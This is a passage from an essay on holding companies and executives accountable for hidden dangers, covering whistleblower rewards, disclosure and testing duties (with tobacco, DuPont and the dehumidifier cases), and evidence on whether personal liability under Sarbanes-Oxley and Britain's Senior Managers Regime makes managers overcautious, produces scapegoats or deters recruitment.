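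Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined frauds reported at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where insiders can often claim a share of what the government recovers, compared with 14 percent in industries where they couldn't. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. Most of the whistleblowers in the study whose names became public said they had been fired, pushed out or given a different job.

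A reward might have brought the task force a second witness against Campbell or Thomas Sandefur. It would also have made that witness easier for defense lawyers to discredit, because a scientist hoping for 30 percent of a tobacco penalty would have had a much larger reason to exaggerate than Merrell Williams did. Rewards work best when the whistleblower brings documents that a jury can judge without relying on his testimony.

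Laws that require companies to keep and disclose safety research depend less on anyone's courage. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency promptly if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $16.5 million, including money for environmental projects, to settle claims that it had withheld findings about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon. The agency didn't have to prove that DuPont had defrauded anybody. But the sum was less than DuPont's sales for one day, and no executive paid any of it.

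A similar duty did lead to convictions of individuals in a case about dehumidifiers that could catch fire. American law gives companies 24 hours to report a dangerous defect in a consumer product. In 2023 a California jury convicted Simon Chu and Charley Loh, executives of companies that distributed the dehumidifiers, of failing to report the defect, but acquitted them of wire fraud. Each later received a prison sentence of more than three years. The reporting charge was simpler than the fraud charge because it depended on whether the executives had known about the defect and kept it from the regulator.

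Neither of those laws covers tobacco, but since 2009 cigarette companies have had to give the FDA their new documents on health effects. If that rule had existed in 1967, Reynolds would have had to report the emphysema in its "mouse house" animals, even if it had sent the results to a lawyer, and Gary Huber might not have spent years rediscovering it.

A company can get around a duty to disclose bad results by not doing the research. The cigarette companies' presidents had apparently agreed on something very similar. A disclosure duty on its own makes such an agreement more attractive, so it needs a duty to test as well. For AI developers, this would mean specifying which dangers to test for and keeping the results, including those for models the company decides not to release.

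### Whether personal liability makes managers too cautious

The usual objection to all these rules is that frightened managers turn down good ideas along with bad ones. Polinsky and Shavell accept this in principle. If courts sometimes mistake careful employees for careless ones, employees will take more care than is worthwhile or avoid useful work.

*Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter, 2010) compared American companies with British and Canadian ones and found that several measures of risk-taking fell in the United States after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. But the act also changed boards and internal controls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of executives' personal liability. It is also unclear whether the risks companies stopped taking were worth taking.

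The British evidence consists of people's accounts. For *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, Hickman and Brener (2024) interviewed senior industry insiders. Some said the regime had made decisions more conscientious, while others described managers who "lawyer up" and protect themselves from blame. Both groups are probably right. Such caution is a real drawback when a bank is choosing which loans to make, but it is largely what personal liability is meant to produce when a company is deciding whether to tell parents that its product is safe.

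### Who gets the blame

Personal liability can also fall on the wrong person. Wells Fargo had fired about 5,300 employees over its fake accounts before Stumpf left. Coffee (2022) argues that executives do respond to the threat of punishment, but that the most senior are much harder to identify and prosecute. He wants to keep companies criminally liable so that they have a reason to turn in the individuals responsible. But a company might hand over a regional manager and protect the president, as RJR-Macdonald seems to have tried to do with Leslie Thompson.

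The British regime partly deals with scapegoating by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. But it could also create a new kind of scapegoat, a compliance manager with a senior title and no power to stop a product launch. Some respondents to the government's consultation worried that reducing the number of senior roles would put too much responsibility on the people who remained. No study cited here measures how often either happens. A sensible precaution is to assign the duty to the person who controls the budget and the launch date.

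### What people stop writing down

Hickman and Brener's interviews give mixed evidence on whether executives who fear personal liability stop keeping honest records, as lawyers often predict. Some interviewees saw managers document decisions more clearly, since they need a record to show that they took reasonable steps. But references for departing staff, which are supposed to stop bad managers moving from firm to firm, had become cautious and vague because employers feared lawsuits.

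Penalties on companies, like penalties on individuals, can make records less candid. The cigarette companies moved their research into lawyers' offices when only the companies faced serious liability. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) compares making companies pay for all misconduct with rewarding them for monitoring and reporting it, because a company that investigates itself may produce the evidence against it. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on professional firms can also discourage monitoring. Both arguments are theoretical, but they suggest lowering the penalty for a company or manager who reports a danger early and keeping it high for one who hides it.

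### Whether good people refuse the job

Six months after Britain's regime began, banks said fewer people wanted senior roles, according to Pinsent Masons' *Six months on, Senior Managers Regime has increased interest in individual accountability* (2016). By 2024, Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally thought the regime had made little difference to recruitment, and they didn't support the story that candidates were demanding "danger money". Some said it put off candidates for part-time board positions.

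The Prudential Regulation Authority likewise found that the initial nervousness had faded by 2020, although it heard concerns that firms might avoid risk by appointing people who resembled their existing executives. These studies include no count of candidates who turned jobs down, and most of the people interviewed had accepted theirs. Complaints about delay have persisted, especially for candidates from abroad or from less regulated industries. The government plans to cut the regulators' deadline for deciding applications from three months to two, which should make hiring easier without reducing what managers have to answer for.
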